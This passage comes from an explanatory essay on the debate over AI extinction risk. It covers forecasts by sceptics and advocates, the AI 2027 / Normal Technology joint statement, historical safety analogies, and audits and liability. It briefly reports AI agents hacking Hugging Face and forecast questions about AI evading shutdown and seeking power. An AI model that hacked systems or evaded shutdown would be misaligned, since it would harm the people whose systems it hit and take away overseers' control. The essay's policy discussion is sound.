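Both sides also said they would learn a lot if their own kind of expert changed their minds. The most informative event would be superforecasters becoming more worried for the sceptics, and well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, becoming much less worried for the advocates. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all in response to that shift among alignment researchers.

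### What each side took from the past

The two camps used history mainly as a starting point. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The advocates started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution, Y2K and the economic growth that followed earlier technologies.

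The starting point had a large effect because both sides reasoned in long chains. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and advocates listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If a chain has five independent steps, each with an even chance, the probability that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The risk of extinction is then about 3 percent if extinction requires all five steps, but about 97 percent if survival does. The arithmetic can't show which outcome is the default, so people rely on their general picture of how the world changes.

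The two camps disagreed about comparing AI's threat to humans with humans' threat to other species. One sceptic asked what evidence there was that any society had ever tried to exterminate cockroaches. That is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to hate people, but a weaker one to the advocates' main worry, that AI could wipe people out without intending to. Most of the species that humans wiped out died from hunting or habitat loss, and nobody planned their extinction.

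One of the six advocates who lowered their estimates gave a historical reason, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. So evidence about the past can change someone's mind about AI, though it was probably easier here because the advocate already considered those extinctions the right comparison.

### Questions that events have begun to answer

Most of the project's questions run until 2030. The table gives the position in December 2026 on five of them.

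| Question | Median advocate | Median sceptic | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Apparently yes |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Apparently open |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | Disputed |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Apparently open |
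| AI predicts events better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Test due in 2030 |

The mathematical problems included the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof of November 2026 seems to settle the first question, although a panel would formally have to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the advocates did. Neither side had expected such a success to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which the median advocate would still put at 20 percent and the median sceptic at 0.12 percent, as they did at the end of the project.

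The answer on testing depends on whether the American system of early access to new models, which is voluntary on paper, counts as a requirement. For the question about disabling an AI system, autonomous hacking counts as seeking power. OpenAI's agents did hack Hugging Face in July 2026, but a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system because of the hacking. METR's reviewers still thought in October that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe mainly because their abilities were limited.

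The forecasting question is already disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares ever newer models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

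The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI in at least one case. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the institute says superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The tournament is only a rough test of the two camps, because its experts covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, but it gives neither camp a track record good enough to settle an argument about what will happen by 2100.

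### What the authors of two rival forecasts agree on

The second attempt brought together Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It began at a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint statement, which the group published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

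Its main agreements on policy are:

- Nobody has solved alignment. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
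- Governments need enough technical expertise of their own to follow what the industry is doing.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The authors also share several forecasts. They expect AI to be at least as important as the internet and to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. They would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

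They disagree about what they call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work alone at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit how fast it could develop, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accept that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, their view would be wrong.

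This affects how much each side relies on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can rely heavily on other controls to manage AI. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

History plays a small part in the statement. The authors compare AI with the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor also compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Both sides can accept such comparisons for AI as it is now, because they agree that it will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. The statement doesn't mention leaded petrol, overpopulation or any other past harm or false alarm. It recommends openness because it expects openness to help under a variety of worldviews, so people can support an audit without first agreeing on what the past shows.

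Agreement based on forecasts may not last, however. In November 2025 all the authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look doubtful. The agreement on policy should last longer, because faster progress gives both sides more reason to want audits and to worry about secrecy.

Another attempt at peacemaking, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), does appeal directly to the past, though it addresses a different split, between people who focus on AI's present social harms and people who fear losing control of it. It cites climate change and COVID-19 as cautionary tales because political division damaged the response to both. The essay mentions these cases only briefly, but advocates and sceptics could both accept the lesson, because it is about how to conduct the argument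 and doesn't imply that either side is right.

### Crawford's solutionism

In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, proposes "solutionism", an attitude to history that takes both the harms and the benefits of technology seriously. He argues that progress brings pollution, accidents and perhaps rogue AI, and that people should investigate such problems at the first hint and then fix them. He denies that there is a trade-off between safety and progress, because he sees safety as part of progress. Solutions don't all have to be technical, since driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving made roads safer, as seat belts did.

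One of Crawford's main examples is electricity. It was supposed to reduce fires by replacing candles and oil lamps, but at first it caused more. By the early 1890s American fire insurers had traced their losses to exposed wires and badly made appliances. They sponsored an organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories, to test products and write standards. Its engineers bent, stretched and soaked wires, and misused machines as careless people or mischievous boys might. They put one cheap toaster on a pine board, and flames enveloped it within six minutes. They also bought goods in shops, in case manufacturers sent them unusually good samples, and inspected hundreds of factories. By 1923 they were labelling more than half a billion items a year.

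Crawford also describes how people learned to test drugs. A 1938 American law required companies to test new drugs for safety but didn't explain how. FDA scientists took about two decades to work out which animals to use, how many, for how long and what to look for. Their 1959 guidelines recommended at least three species, including one that was not a rodent. The thalidomide case shows why that advice was sensible, because rats and mice tolerate the drug well.

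An advocate could object that people learned all this from disasters they survived. Until the insurers' engineers built a furnace to test columns, real fires were the only severe test of a building. Solutionism depends on people being able to learn from failures, and the advocates' main fear is a first failure that leaves nobody to learn from it. The advice to "investigate at the first hint" helps only if a hint comes early enough and people know how to investigate it.

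A sceptic could object to the claim that there is no trade-off, since Crawford's own account of the catalytic converter includes drawbacks. Engineers first reduced emissions by adjusting the timing of the spark, which made cars burn more fuel, and the converters needed so much rare metal that miners had to dig up about a ton of rock for each car. The benefits outweighed these drawbacks, since by the early 1980s carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust had fallen by 96 percent. But Japan's closure of its reactors shows that a safety measure can also cause more deaths than it is likely to prevent. Somebody still has to decide how much to spend on each hint of danger, even though most may turn out to be false alarms.

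The objections don't refute solutionism, but they show that it doesn't settle the main dispute. Both camps could call themselves solutionists and still disagree about whether people could fix the first serious problem with superintelligence.

### Whether historical comparisons change minds

Writers on both sides treat stories about the past as persuasive, but nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether such stories change people's views of AI risk. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest, but the headlines participants read didn't compare AI to anything in history.

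Research on other subjects suggests that historical comparisons can influence people's judgment, and not always for the better. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published a study in which students read about an invented international crisis. Some versions included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others included details that recalled Vietnam, though none of these details were relevant to how anyone should respond. Students who read the Second World War versions recommended a more forceful intervention, although they did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war.

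If AI is similar, a chapter on asbestos may make readers more worried, and a list of unfounded panics may reassure them, without either teaching them anything about AI. Researchers could easily test this by giving one group an account of leaded petrol, another an account of a false alarm and a third an unrelated text, and then asking all of them about AI. They could also test whether reading both accounts cancels the effect or just confuses people.

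### Outside tests, incident reports and liability

Some measures have a good record and don't require the two camps to agree about superintelligence. The clearest example is testing or review by someone other than the maker. Frances Kelsey's review kept thalidomide off the American market, while leaded petrol was sold for forty years with little independent testing.

The case for incident reporting is also strong. It helped Kelsey with thalidomide, and it helped aircraft makers after the Comet crashes. AI companies have sometimes discovered or disclosed incidents many months late. A duty to report them quickly would cost fairly little, which should appeal to sceptics. The sceptics of 2023 gave little weight to theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, and incident reports could provide that kind of evidence. If the reported incidents stayed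 minor for years, advocates would have some reason to worry less.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it does. Sceptics may prefer it to a ban because a company whose product harms nobody pays little. It can also involve insurers, who have sometimes noticed danger early, as with electrical fires and asbestos. But liability works badly when victims can't prove who harmed them, as with lead in children's blood. It also can't deter a company from risking more damage than its assets could cover, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Advocates would therefore want liability in addition to other measures. The joint statement doesn't mention liability.

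The American government has recently obtained promises on the first of these measures. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments made in September. They partly meet the requests in the joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, although that statement called for compulsory disclosure and for auditors to evaluate models throughout training. The announced deadlines do not cover incident reporting or liability.

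How well the audits work will depend largely on who the auditors answer to. Manufacturers paid Underwriters' Laboratories for testing too, but its sponsors were fire insurers, who lost money if it approved a dangerous product. An auditor hired by an AI company has no such stake in finding faults and may lose a client by finding too many. The auditors will also need to know what to test for, which took the FDA's scientists two decades to work out for drugs. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
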